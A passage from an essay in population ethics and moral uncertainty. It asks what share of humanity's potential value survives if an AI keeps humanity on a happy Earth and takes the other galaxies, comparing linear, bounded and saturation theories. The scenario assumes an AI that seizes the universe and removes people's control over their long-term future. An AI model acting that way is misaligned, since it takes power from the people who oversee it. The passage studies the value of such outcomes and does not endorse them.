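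Timid theories don't avoid long shots either. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, historians in a utopia are almost certain that the past was wonderful but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. Under a timid theory, if the past was wonderful, the world's value is already close to the ceiling, so further benefits add little. It may therefore be better to help a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true than to help everyone only if it is false.

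One could instead ignore very small probabilities, but any cutoff seems arbitrary. A cutoff just above 0.001% would let us refuse Moorhouse and MacAskill's gamble, but we would still have to prefer a 0.0011% chance of a sufficiently large payoff to any guaranteed utopia, which is hardly more attractive.

### Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

Wilkinson argues that uncertainty about things we can't affect may give us reason to take the gamble anyway. Suppose we care about the total value of everything that ever exists, and are very unsure what that total is. A guaranteed utopia raises the total by a fixed amount. If our uncertainty is spread widely enough, that increase only slightly raises the probability that the total exceeds any particular level. A 0.001% chance of a vastly better future can raise that probability by more, whatever the level.

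One option stochastically dominates another when it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Almost everyone accepts that the dominant option is better, including people who reject expected value. If our uncertainty about value elsewhere in the universe follows one family of probability distributions with many extreme values, a gamble dominates a guaranteed outcome only if the spread of that uncertainty is at least the guaranteed value divided by the probability of winning. In the solar-system case, this minimum spread is 100,000 utopias, which is small compared with our uncertainty about life in the rest of the universe. Wilkinson cites an argument by the philosopher Christian Tarsney that this uncertainty has roughly the right shape.

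Suppose the uncertainty is about the ancient Indus Valley civilisation, and years of archaeology could remove it. Someone who rejects fanaticism may have to prefer the gamble today while knowing that, whatever the archaeologists found, they would then prefer the utopia. Wilkinson considers this deeply irrational and calls the argument the Indology objection. A theory with a ceiling on value can avoid this objection by letting the choice depend on what the archaeologists find, but it is then open to the Egyptology objection.

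In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) examines this argument and Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant events, and finds that the general principles behind them are inconsistent with fanaticism. The arguments can still work if the principles apply only to simple gambles, but this makes the principles less compelling.

Fanaticism has other problems. It allows a lottery with an endless series of ever larger and less likely prizes to be better than any of its prizes. A winner would always want to exchange the prize for a new ticket, even though the new ticket is no better than the old one. Beckstead and Thomas also argue that a reckless person must prefer any chance, however small, of an infinite payoff to any finite good.

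This last result could undermine the calculation of the kept share. If infinite value is possible, a linear theory might require us to compare futures by their chances of producing it, and the number of galaxies would matter only through its effect on those chances. The figure of 5 × 10^-30 therefore depends on the assumption that we can set infinite value aside.

The literature doesn't settle whether fanaticism is true. But because the affectable universe is finite, a linear theory only has to be separable up to about 20 billion galaxies to give Earth a tiny share. It doesn't have to be fanatical about every possible payoff. The arguments about distant lives give separability considerable support, but accepting it means accepting gambles that almost everyone would refuse.

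### A tiny share can be an enormous good

Even if value grows in proportion to resources, keeping only Earth can be worth a great deal in absolute terms. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) makes the general point that a future could be "truly wonderful, compared to the current world" and still fall radically short of what is possible.

A billion years at today's population would mean 8 × 10^16 lives on Earth, ten million times as many as there are now. On the total view, each of those lives counts in full, even if other galaxies go unused. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was vastly larger than they had thought. On a linear theory, this discovery made Earth a much smaller fraction of what humanity might achieve without making anyone's life on Earth less valuable.

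The relevant comparison depends on the choice being made. A policy that raised by ten percentage points the chance that a hostile AI spares Earth would add 8 × 10^15 lives in expectation, a million times the present population. On the total view, that is worth far more than almost any ordinary good deed, but it is only 5 × 10^-31 of the value of the best feasible future. A policy that raised the chance of that future by one part in 10^28 would be worth 200 times as much.

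## The share when value levels off

Many people would say that a free, happy and lasting Earth is most of what humanity could want. They might be glad of more galaxies full of people, but they wouldn't call that future billions of times better. This judgement conflicts with any resource-linear theory. It fits a bounded theory, on which value approaches a ceiling as people use more resources. If a happy Earth is close to that ceiling, humanity loses little value by not getting the galaxies. Bounded theories also avoid the implication that a tiny chance of enormous value can be better than a sure good outcome, which makes linear theories hard to accept.

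### How soon value saturates

A simple formula for a bounded theory is

*v = 1 − exp(−r/k)*

Here r is the amount of resources people use well, and k sets how soon value levels off. Value reaches 63% of its ceiling when r equals k, and 95% when r is three times k. When r is much smaller than k, v is almost exactly r/k, so value is nearly proportional to resources.

We can measure both in Earths, where one Earth is the sunlight that reaches the planet. The affectable universe then amounts to about 2 × 10^29 Earths. For each k in this table, the universe's total value is almost exactly 1, so each entry is also the share of value that survives if humanity keeps only Earth.

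| Value of k | Earth | Solar system | Milky Way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of an Earth | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten Earths | 0.095 | 1 | 1 |
| The Sun's whole output | 5 × 10^-10 | 0.63 | 1 |

Earth's share falls from 95% when k is a third of an Earth to 1% when k is a hundred Earths. That range is narrow, since k could be as large as the affectable universe, which is 29 orders of magnitude larger than Earth, or even larger. A ceiling on value therefore makes custody a good outcome only if value levels off at about the scale of a single planet.

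Intuitions about good futures don't settle k, partly because it is unclear what r should measure. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an illustrative value of 0.8 to their common-sense utopia, which needs no more than the solar system. If r is all the sunlight available in the solar system, k is about 1.2 billion Earths and a happy Earth is worth less than a billionth. But the utopia has only a hundred billion people, who wouldn't need most of that light. If r is the number of people alive at one time, k is 62 billion people, and an Earth with today's population is worth 0.12. An Earth that could hold all hundred billion would be worth 0.8.

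People who find the utopia nearly perfect are probably thinking of the lives in it rather than the energy it uses, so the higher figures seem closer to what they mean.

### A ceiling on the universe or on humanity's contribution

The most natural bounded theory caps the value of the universe as a whole. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that such a theory is linear in practice. The universe is probably far larger than the part we can observe, and may be infinite, so it very likely contains a vast number of other civilisations. Humanity's actions therefore change the total only slightly, and over such a small change a smooth curve is almost a straight line.

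The share of value that survives if humanity keeps only Earth can depend heavily on what other civilisations do. Another bounded formula is v = x/(x + k), where x is all the resources that anyone in the universe uses well and k is a third of Earth's resources. If the rest of the universe is empty, the surviving share is 0.75. If other civilisations use a million times the resources of the affectable universe, the share falls to 5 × 10^-30, the same as on a linear theory.

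But the argument depends on the shape of the curve. With the exponential formula, if others already use an amount B, humanity adds

*exp(−B/k) × [1 − exp(−r/k)]*

Other civilisations reduce the value of everything humanity does by the factor exp(−B/k). This factor is the same whether humanity has one planet or all the galaxies, so it cancels when we compare them, and Earth still keeps 95% of the value if k is a third of an Earth. A curve looks straight only over distances that are short compared with the scale on which it bends. The exponential curve bends on the same scale everywhere, so adding other civilisations doesn't make it look any straighter. The judgement that a happy Earth is nearly as good as possible doesn't favour one curve over the other.

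We could instead put the ceiling on the difference humanity makes, and ignore what exists elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that this can favour an option that is worse for the universe at every level of probability. For example, suppose the rest of the universe contains either nothing or 100 units of value, with equal chances, and humanity has two options:

- It can add 100 units in either case, so the total is 100 or 200.
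- It can add 201 units if the rest is empty and 1 unit if it isn't, so the total is 201 or 101.

The total is equally likely to be high or low under both options, but each possible total is one unit higher under the second. Humanity's own contribution is a reliable 100 under the first option and either 201 or 1 under the second. If the ceiling on that contribution is low enough, the theory ranks the first option higher, even though it makes the universe worse overall. In the terms of the last section, the theory violates stochastic dominance.

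That is a serious problem for anyone who wants the universe to be as good as possible, but it matters less to someone who judges humanity's future by what humanity does with it.

### Counting good and bad things

A bounded theory also needs a rule for combining good things, such as flourishing lives, with bad things, such as suffering. Joint counting subtracts the bad from the good and applies the bounded function to the result. Separate counting applies a bounded function to each total first and then combines them. If g is the amount of good and b the amount of bad, the two rules are

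*joint: v(g − b)*

*separate: v(g) + v(−b)*

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with ten units of good and one of bad to a future with five units of good and none of bad. Under the exponential formula with k = 3 units, and with bad things valued by the same formula with the sign reversed, the first future is worth 0.95 on joint counting and 0.68 on separate counting. The second is worth 0.81 on both. Separate counting ranks the second future higher because extra good things add less and less value near the ceiling, while the first bad things count almost in full.

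This makes the value of large civilisations very fragile. Suppose humanity fills 10^22 stars with excellent lives but devotes one part in 10^22 of its resources, about one star system, to bad ones. The same fraction of the world's roughly $400 trillion in wealth would be four millionths of a cent. If one good star system is enough to get more than halfway to the ceiling, one bad star system is enough to get more than halfway to the floor, so the civilisation is worth less than 0.5 overall.

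Moorhouse and MacAskill use this example to argue that very good futures are hard to reach. It also implies that Earth alone may do surprisingly well. If k is a third of an Earth and people devote 1% of the planet's resources to bad things, Earth is worth 0.92. A civilisation with all the galaxies would do better only if it devoted less than one part in 7 × 10^30 of its resources to bad things. On this theory, the best feasible future might be small, since a civilisation that stayed near home would have far less opportunity to commit serious wrongs.

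Earth would have to be free of most serious wrongs, though, and today's Earth isn't. Tens of billions of farm animals live in misery each year, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing so far. Restoring wild nature could make things worse. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, conservatively count 10^11 wild mammals and 10^13 fish alive today. They suggest that the average welfare of such animals is very close to zero, because most of them have short lives, and that it is probably negative if welfare consists of pleasure and pain. An AI that preserved the biosphere might therefore preserve a great deal of suffering along with it. (Any suffering the AI causes elsewhere is a separate matter, for a later section.)

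Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that there is a meaningful floor on how bad things can get. On separate counting with a floor, once a world is bad enough, a small amount of good could justify adding an enormous amount of suffering. Removing the floor avoids this but makes large civilisations even more fragile. A universe-wide civilisation with one part in 10^22 of its resources going to bad things would be worth about −60 million, while an Earth with 1% of its resources going to bad things would still be worth 0.92.

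Large civilisations lose much less value to the bad things in them on joint counting than on separate counting. The choice of method matters less for Earth. If a tenth of the planet's resources went to bad things, Earth would be worth 0.91 on joint counting and 0.67 on separate counting.

The trouble with joint counting is that a tiny change can turn a worthless universe into a nearly perfect one. Suppose it takes N units of good to cancel one unit of bad. A million galaxies of bad lives and N million galaxies of good ones would then together be exactly as good as extinction. Adding a common-sense utopia around one star would make the whole future nearly as good as possible. If the value of bad things has no lower limit, joint counting may also favour human extinction, because even a slight chance of a very bad future could outweigh a large chance of an excellent one.

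### When only the average matters

On an average view, the value of a population is the average welfare of its members, so its size doesn't matter in itself. If we count only people who live from now on, and people on Earth are as well off as people in the galaxies would have been, the kept share is 1.

Extra resources could still matter by making individuals better off. If a mind's welfare kept growing in proportion to the energy it used, the highest average welfare would come from giving everything to a few enormous minds. On a view that values average welfare, value would then grow almost in proportion to resources, and Earth's share would be tiny again.

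The usual average view also counts everyone who has ever lived. Tarsney and Thomas prove that when the background population (those who exist whatever we do) is large enough, this view ranks outcomes in the same way as a critical-level view. The critical level is the average welfare of the background population. Adding n lives with average welfare w to Z background lives with average welfare c raises the overall average by

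*n × (w − c) / (n + Z)*

The kept share is close to n/(n + Z) if people on Earth and in the galaxies would be equally well off and the galaxies could hold many more people than the background population. A billion years at today's population gives n = 8 × 10^16.

| Background population | Size | Earth's kept share |
|---|---|---|
| Past humans | 10^11 | 0.999999 |
| Past mammals | 6.6 × 10^17 | 0.11 |
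| Past vertebrates | 5 × 10^20 | 0.0002 |
| One large alien civilisation | 10^30 | 8 × 10^-14 |

The animal figures are Tarsney and Thomas's low estimates. For mammals, they assume that 10^11 have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them die each year. For vertebrates, they assume that 10^13 have been alive at any time over the past 500 million years.

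So even on an average view, a happy Earth may not be worth much. Its value depends on whether the average includes mice, fish and aliens. If we weight each mammal by its lifespan and the number of neurons in its cortex, the mammalian background shrinks to the equivalent of 2.3 × 10^13 people, and Earth's share rises to 0.9997. Tarsney and Thomas object that such weights conflict with equal consideration and would probably imply that some humans count for less than others.

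Someone could also restrict the average to lives that our choices might still affect. Tarsney and Thomas think this gives up the idea of making the world as a whole better. The restriction can also lead people with identical values to work against each other. In their example, A first creates one person, either with welfare 0 who dies before B's choice or with welfare −1 who lives after it. B then creates either three people with welfare 5 or one person with welfare 6. If A creates the person at 0, B can ignore that person and will create the one at 6, for an overall average of 3. If A creates the person at −1, B will create the three at 5 to offset that person's effect on the average, which is then 3.5. So A creates the person at −1, although both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

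Tarsney, Geruso and Spears consider a variant that adds up the average welfare of each generation in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (2023). On this view, Earth's share depends on how long humanity lasts rather than on how many people there are. If humanity on Earth lasts a billion years and a civilisation among the stars would have lasted a trillion, Earth's share is 0.001. If the AI supplied Earth with light for the full trillion years, the share could be 1. Tarsney and colleagues object that the value of adding a life would still depend on other lives that seem irrelevant to it, such as those of its contemporaries.

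### The Saturation View

William MacAskill and Christian Tarsney have developed a theory in which the ceiling on value comes from variety. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), MacAskill's draft account of the theory, begins with two imaginary worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people lead excellent and very different lives. In Homogeneity, the same number of people are all exact copies of the best-off person in Variety.

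Most theories of population ethics imply that Homogeneity is better than Variety, even though Variety seems better. Raising everyone in Variety to the level of its best-off person would improve that world. It would then have the same number of people at each level of welfare as Homogeneity, so on most theories the two would be equally good. Homogeneity must therefore be better than the original Variety. If digital minds are possible, the best future on these theories would consist almost entirely of copies of whichever mind produces the most welfare per unit of resources.

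On the Saturation View, the value of a world depends on how much of a landscape of experience types it lights up. Each point in the landscape is a type of experience, which might be defined by its emotional quality, complexity and content, and similar types lie close together. How good an experience is doesn't form part of its type. To find the value of a world:

1. For every good experience, add intensity at its own point in proportion to how good it is, and a smaller amount at nearby points.
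2. Convert the total intensity at each point into illumination, using a concave function φ that levels off at 1.
3. Add up the illumination over the whole landscape, giving each region a weight for how much value is available there.
4. Do the same for bad experiences and subtract the result.

In symbols,

*V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) ds − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) ds*

Here s is a point in the landscape, C(s) is the most value available there, and I⁺ and I⁻ are the intensities of good and bad experience.

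Forethought's simplest example uses φ(x) = x/(x + 1). Ignoring spillover to nearby points, three identical experiences with an intensity of 1 each are worth 0.75 in total, because their intensities are added at the same point before φ is applied. Three very different experiences are worth 0.5 each, for a total of 1.5. Each additional copy of an experience adds value, but less than the one before. Total value has a ceiling because the landscape contains a limited amount of value and φ never exceeds 1 at any point.

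Two further assumptions make the theory behave like the total view in ordinary cases. Soft saturation means φ is almost a straight line until there are very many similar experiences. For example, if φ(x) = x/(1 + x^10)^(1/10), value is still proportional to intensity to within one part in 10,000 when a point is halfway to full brightness. Tiny reach means a single type of experience lights only a very small part of the landscape.

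Under the theory, experiences that are barely worth having can also light only a limited part of the landscape, however many there are. This blocks the "repugnant conclusion" that a large enough number of barely good lives is better than any number of wonderful ones.

### How much of the landscape Earth could cover

MacAskill thinks coming close to the ceiling would take "trillions of trillions" of different forms of life or experience. If one form covers at most 10^-24 of the landscape, n lives or experiences can cover at most n × 10^-24 of it.

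How much of the landscape Earth could cover depends on whether we count lives or experiences. Earth's 8 × 10^16 lives could cover at most 8 × 10^-8 of it. But MacAskill prefers to count experiences. If each lasts three seconds, a century-long life contains about a billion of them, and people on Earth would have 8 × 10^25. That is 80 times the number of forms, enough to cover all of the landscape if the experiences were varied enough. An Earth full of digital minds could have far more experiences.

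Human experiences probably aren't varied enough to achieve most of the possible value. In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, a follow-up to the draft, MacAskill says that even a future of utter joy and great diversity could achieve only a small fraction of that value if all its lives were of human origin or inspiration. Types of mind that resemble AIs or aliens might fill most of the landscape. People on Earth could reach those regions by designing new kinds of digital minds, if the AI allowed it, but some types of experience might need a mind too large for one planet to power.

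Coverage is also only an upper limit on value, because a type of experience with few copies adds little. To illustrate soft saturation, Forethought suggests that a type might need 10^36 copies to reach half its maximum value. With 10^24 types, it would take 10^60 experiences to bring them all to that halfway point. People on Earth would have less than 10^-34 of that number. Bostrom's 10^58 digital lives would contain 10^67 experiences, enough to bring all the types close to their maximum value. Earth would then keep less than one part in 10^34 of the potential value with biological people, and about one part in 10^24 if its sunlight ran as many digital minds as possible.

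If value leveled off after a few dozen copies of each type, a sufficiently varied Earth could have most of the value. So the view that value levels off is, by itself, compatible with Earth keeping almost any share of the value.

### Objections to the Saturation View

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes somebody's life worse and nobody's better. MacAskill replies that the claim is about the pattern of value in the world, not whether each person gains from variety, and that anyone who rejects all such claims must also deny that art or nature has value apart from its benefits to people.

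He also compares the choice to one within a single life. Most people offered a very long life would choose many different wonderful experiences over repeating the best moment endlessly, even if they would never get bored. The comparison has some force, but one person enjoys all the variety in a long life, and there may be no one who experiences all the variety across a universe.

Another reader of the post suggests that relationships may be part of welfare and may require people to differ. If so, ordinary theories already favour varied communities. They might still recommend endless copies of an improved Earth, but the reader doesn't find that obviously worse than a more varied universe. If a second copy of Earth is worth as much as the first, value keeps growing in proportion to resources, and Earth's share would be smaller than if value levelled off.

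The theory can also favour inequality. If the world already contains many people with similar, moderately good lives, giving extra resources to one person with an unusual life may be better than sharing them equally. MacAskill accepts this but points out that making someone richer adds variety only if their life becomes different in kind, because welfare isn't part of an experience's type. When variety stays the same, inequality never makes things better.

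Bad experiences are harder for the view to handle. If their badness levels off as the value of good ones does, then once a world has enough suffering of some kind, adding much more of it could be worthwhile for the sake of one barely good life. Forethought calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and considers the view's treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it. Letting bad experiences add up without limit would avoid this problem but bring back extreme gambles over bad outcomes. MacAskill is less sure that varied tortures are worse than uniform ones, and notes that the theory could treat all suffering as a single type.

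In an infinite universe, every type of experience may already exist infinitely many times. Each type's value would then be at its ceiling, and nothing humanity did could add more. Forethought's preferred answer is to use hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities, so that one more good experience still adds an infinitely small amount of value. Good and bad choices then differ in value again, but with a curve like x/(x + 1), the difference is proportional to the number of experiences added within each type. A more varied Earth would still do somewhat better than a uniform one, but the Saturation View would no longer give Earth a large share just because value has a ceiling.

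Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticises the view for being fitted to its authors' moral intuitions rather than derived from independent facts. MacAskill openly says in his draft that the landscape and its distances can be treated as mathematical structures chosen to produce an attractive theory. Philosophers test every theory of value partly against intuitions, so the criticism is less damaging than it sounds. But we can't use intuitions about two imaginary worlds to determine whether a type saturates after a hundred copies or after 10^36, and Earth's share depends on that number.

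### Goods that do not grow with resources

Some goods may be fully achievable on one planet. If humanity survives on Earth, settling another galaxy would not make its survival more complete. The same may be true of the survival of a language, a religious tradition, a family line or a species. Forethought gives the related examples of Michelangelo's original *David*, which is worth more than any copy, and the first journey to the South Pole, which was a greater achievement than the thousandth.

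Such goods are central to many moral outlooks. Forethought lists what different traditions find gravely wrong with the present world, including loss of faith, the decline of marriage, extreme inequality and the destruction of ecosystems. None of these complaints is about having too few people or leaving other stars empty. Fixing what a tradition objects to on Earth might achieve most of what that tradition hopes for.

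A theory can combine these goods with others that grow with resources:

*v = w × (goods that Earth can hold in full) + (1 − w) × (goods that need more resources)*

Each bracket runs from 0 to 1, and w is the weight of the goods that don't scale. If w is 0.3 and Earth has all of those goods but almost none of the others, its share is about 0.3. The simple saturating formula gives Earth an intermediate share only if k is close to the size of a planet, but this one can do so even if the other goods saturate only at the scale of galaxies.

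But as with the irreplaceable things on Earth in the last section, w can be large only if the value of additional flourishing lives has a ceiling, or if goods such as humanity's continuation are worth an astronomical number of such lives.

Custody might also destroy some of the goods that don't need galaxies. Humanity's languages, families and religions could continue, but the AI would probably make the great discoveries and reach the stars first. Human projects might then seem like amateur pursuits. People would also lose control over their long-term future, however much freedom they had in their daily lives.

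The loss could be severe if the value of each good depends on the others. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be more like a product of several factors than a sum. Suppose an Earth under custody scores 0.9 for happiness, 0.9 for diversity and 0.1 for self-government. The average of these scores is 0.63, but their product is 0.08. An AI that let people run Earth's affairs could raise the self-government score considerably without giving them more resources.

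## Combining the answers under moral uncertainty

Under custody, humanity keeps about 5 × 10^-30 of its potential value if a resource-linear theory is right, and perhaps 0.8 if value levels off at about the scale of one planet. These estimates differ by 29 orders of magnitude. Anyone who takes the arguments on both sides seriously will be sure of neither theory, and so needs a way to combine the two answers.

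The simplest rule is to follow whichever theory seems most likely. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, point out that the result then depends on how we count theories. Someone might have 10% credence in egoism and 90% in utilitarianism, split evenly among ten versions of it. Each version gets 9%, so the rule selects egoism.

The same thing can happen with custody. Suppose someone has 40% credence in a linear theory and 60% in a bounded one, so the rule gives Earth 0.8. They then notice that the bounded theory comes in two versions with slightly different ceilings, and give each 30%. The linear theory now has the highest credence, so the answer drops to 5 × 10^-30, although they have learned nothing about Earth or the galaxies.

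The most popular alternative is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. For each option, we weight its value under each theory by our credence in that theory, then add up the results. This treats uncertainty about morality like uncertainty about facts. But it works only if the values under different theories are on a common scale, and nobody has found an agreed way to construct one.

### Three theories and a happy Earth

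Moorhouse and MacAskill use three utilitarian theories to illustrate the problem. On the linear theory, value has no upper or lower limit. On the two-sided theory, it has both. On the one-sided theory, value has an upper limit, but suffering can make things worse without limit. The table gives their figures, with a column added for Earth.

| Theory | Best feasible future | Common-sense utopia | Happy Earth under custody | Extinction | Worst feasible future |
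|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 0.0001 | 5 × 10^-30 | 0 | −1 |
| Two-sided | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| One-sided | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | −10,000 |

The figures 0.0001 and −10,000 are placeholders for something tiny and something enormous. The Earth column assumes that the planet holds the utopia's hundred billion people, that value levels off as population grows, and that the AI does nothing good or bad with the rest of the universe.

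If we put a third of our credence in each theory, the utopia's average value is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3, or about 0.53. Earth's average is also about 0.53, because replacing 0.0001 with 5 × 10^-30 lowers the average by only 0.00003.

On this scale, Earth's combined share is almost exactly our credence in bounded theories multiplied by Earth's share on those theories, because the linear theory adds almost nothing. If Earth had only today's population, which the earlier formula values at 0.12, the combined share would be 0.08. With the larger population and 99% credence in the linear theory, it would be 0.008. To get it below one in a million, we would have to be more than 99.9998% sure that value doesn't level off. So if this scale is the right one, even slight doubt about the linear theory makes the combined share much larger than the tiny share that theory gives by itself.

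### How the scale changes the answer

Moorhouse and MacAskill call the choice of scale "entirely arbitrary". Multiplying every value on the linear theory by a thousand would not change how that theory ranks options and gambles, because the rankings depend only on the ratios between differences in value. But it would greatly change the average across theories.

We can write the combined share as

*combined share = Σ (p × s × v) / Σ (p × s)*

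For each theory, p is our credence in it, v is the share of value Earth keeps under it, and s is its stakes, the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future, measured on a common scale. The calculation above sets s to 1 for every theory. If the linear theory's stakes are S times those of the two bounded theories, Earth's combined share is about 1.6 / (2 + S). That is 0.53 when S is 1, 0.016 when S is 100, and about one in a million when S is 1.6 million.

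An intertheoretic comparison fixes the stakes by choosing something on whose size the theories agree. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider five choices, and applying each of them to Earth gives these results:

| What the theories agree on | Stakes (linear : two-sided : one-sided) | Earth's combined share |
|---|---|---|
| Gap from extinction to best future | 1 : 1 : 1 | 0.53 |
| Gap from worst to best future | 1 : 1 : 0.0002 | 0.40 |
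| Gap from worst future to extinction | 1 : 1 : 0.0001 | 0.40 |
| One standard deviation of value | 32 : 1 : 1 | 0.05 |
| Pairwise comparison | 10,000 : 1 : 1 | 0.0002 |

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the methods in the top three rows because they depend on the size of the affectable universe. When astronomers discovered around the 1920s that it was over a billion times larger than they had thought, the best feasible future became over a billion times better on the linear theory. If we still set the value of that future at 1, the value of everything of a familiar size must shrink by the same factor. Someone deciding whether to save a city would then have to give the linear theory less than a billionth of its former weight, although the number of people in the city hadn't changed.

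This objection seems strong. The discovery greatly raised the long-run stakes according to linear theories, so it would be very odd if it also made those theories irrelevant to ordinary choices.

### Equalising the variance

Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more plausible to equalise the variance of value across theories. We take a fixed probability distribution over how the future might go, calculate the standard deviation of value on each theory, and rescale the theories until the standard deviations are equal. The main argument for this is fairness, since no theory then has higher stakes than another in general.

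The result depends on how unlikely the best futures are. Suppose the distribution gives extinction 20% and divides the rest between the utopia and the best feasible future. On the bounded theories, value varies mainly between extinction and everything else. On the linear theory, extinction and the utopia are both nearly worthless, so almost all the variation comes from the chance of the best future. The smaller this chance is, the more we have to scale up the linear theory's values to give them the same standard deviation as those of the bounded theories.

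| Chance of the best feasible future | Linear stakes, relative to bounded | Earth's combined share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.51 |
| 1% | 3.2 | 0.31 |
| 0.01% | 32 | 0.05 |

Adding a one-in-100,000 chance of the worst feasible future to the bottom row would roughly halve Earth's share again, to 0.026. That chance accounts for nearly all the variance under the one-sided theory, so equalising variance across theories shrinks everything else under that theory, including the value of a happy Earth.

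Equalising variance therefore lowers the answer, but it stays far above 10^-30. The method avoids the objection about the 1920s only if the distribution is fixed. If we revised the distribution whenever astronomers found more galaxies, we would scale down the linear theory as before.

### Comparing the theories in pairs

The pairwise method relies on things that seem to have the same value under two theories. Suffering counts without limit under both the linear theory and the one-sided theory, so Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that each amount of suffering is equally bad under both. They support this by imagining one-sided theories with lower and lower ceilings. In the limit, nothing good counts at all, which is strict negative utilitarianism. Utilitarians and negative utilitarians plausibly agree about how bad suffering is and disagree only about whether happiness can make up for it.

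The one-sided and two-sided theories treat good outcomes identically, so the distance from zero to the ceiling is plausibly the same on both. Linking the two comparisons puts all three theories on one scale. The worst feasible future is −10,000 on the one-sided theory and must be equally bad on the linear theory, so we multiply the linear values by 10,000. The best feasible future is then worth 10,000 on the linear theory and 1 on the others.

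With realistic numbers in place of the placeholder, Earth's share falls much further. Suppose each life of suffering is as bad as the first good life is good, and the bounded theories follow the exponential formula from the last section, with a value of 0.8 for a hundred billion people. If the galaxies could hold people as densely as Earth does, they could hold 2 × 10^40 people. The linear theory's stakes would then be about 3 × 10^29 times those of the bounded theories, and Earth's combined share would be 10^-29, only twice its share on the linear theory alone.

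The theories could instead be linked by agreement on the value of a happy Earth, which would make Earth's combined share about 1.5 × 10^-29. Agreement on the value of almost anything of human size gives a similarly tiny share, because the galaxies can then be enormously valuable on the linear theory. Earth's share is large only if the theories agree on the value of something as large as the universe, or on a statistical measure of how much futures vary in value.

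Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that, on the most plausible comparisons, the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is larger on the linear theory, though they don't claim to have settled which comparison is correct. They infer that linear theories should have the most influence when all the options are better than extinction. This implies that a person with equal credence in the three theories should put Earth's combined share below 0.53, and perhaps very far below it.

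### When large populations decide the matter

Greaves and Ord reach a similar conclusion from population ethics in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*. They compare the total view with several other views, including the average view, theories on which each extra person adds less value than the last, and theories on which only people who already exist count. They calculate which option has the higher expected value as the number of possible people grows.

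One of their cases is the choice to settle other planets when doing so would leave people now alive somewhat worse off. On the total view, the benefit grows without limit as the number of colonies rises, while the loss on the rival views that oppose settlement never exceeds some fixed amount. So however small our credence in the total view, settlement has the higher expected value if there are enough colonies.

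This happens even with small colonies. Greaves and Ord suppose that humanity could settle 100,000 planets for 200,000 years each, and that each planet would have a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. Setting out would reduce everyone's quality of life on Earth by 10% for a century. If the total view and a theory that counts only existing people give the same value to improving an existing person's life, the benefit on the total view is 100 million times the loss on the other theory, so a credence of more than about one in 100 million in the total view is enough to favour settlement.

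Custody is like this case, except that the settlement is permanently ruled out and far more planets are at stake. Greaves and Ord's result therefore suggests that if we have even a slight credence in the total view, we should treat the loss of the galaxies as the most important fact about custody.

Greaves and Ord's result requires the exchange rate between theories to stay the same as the population grows. Keeping the gap in value between extinction and the best future constant changes that rate. Each extra galaxy then makes a life count for less under the linear theory, so that theory never prevails just because the universe is large, and Earth can keep a combined share of 0.53 in a universe of any size. Greaves and Ord say their result can still hold under some statistical methods, but in more complicated circumstances.

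The theory that prevails may also be a critical-level view rather than the total view. Under this rule, credence in several such views works like credence in a single view whose critical level is their credence-weighted average. For example, 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a view with critical level c work like 50% credence in a view with critical level c/5. Filling the galaxies would be enormously valuable if the settlers' lives were above that average level, and enormously bad if their lives were good but below it. In the second case, an AI that confined humanity to Earth would have prevented a disaster.

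### Fanaticism between theories

The obvious objection is that this lets an unlikely theory determine what someone should do merely because its stakes are high. Newberry and Ord give the example of a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human. Someone with very little credence in it might still have to organise their whole life around avoiding insects.

A similar calculation for custody looks just as bad. On the pairwise scale with realistic numbers, a credence of one in 10^24 in the linear theory would be enough to justify giving up a safe and happy Earth for a 0.001% chance of the best feasible future and a 99.999% chance of extinction. The earlier objection to fanaticism was about unlikely outcomes, but here the theory itself is also unlikely.

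Greaves and Ord reply that our credence in the total view shouldn't be so low. The view is a natural extension of how most people compare populations of the same size, and a sizeable minority of specialists accept it, so Greaves and Ord suggest that our credence should probably be at least 1%. People sensibly insure their homes against losses less likely than that. They think it reasonable to reject the rule in extreme cases, as when an unarmed mugger promises any reward you name in return for your wallet. But even if the rule fails there, it might still work for ordinary risks.

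This reply works well for their examples, which involve modest sacrifices, but it is less convincing for the gamble with Earth. Even with 1% credence in the linear theory, the chance that the theory is true and the gamble pays off is only one in ten million.

The rule is also vulnerable to theories with even higher stakes. Greaves and Ord discuss "hysterical" versions of a theory, which have the same rankings but treat everything as a million times more important. A bounded theory on which everything matters 10^40 times as much as on the ordinary version would outweigh the linear theory even with a credence of one in a billion, and would bring Earth's combined share back to about 0.8. The natural response is to have almost no credence in such inflated theories, but this requires a reason why an inflated bounded theory is so much less credible than a linear one. Under the pairwise method,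 the reason might be that the linear theory's high stakes come from counting more people, whereas nothing comparable explains the inflated theory's extra importance.

### A parliament of theories

Several philosophers have tried to avoid a common scale. Bostrom proposed in 2006 that we imagine a moral parliament, and later developed the idea with Ord. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to our credence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote, and we do whatever they decide. A theory with high stakes gets no extra delegates, so it can't dominate the parliament just because it assigns high stakes to every issue.

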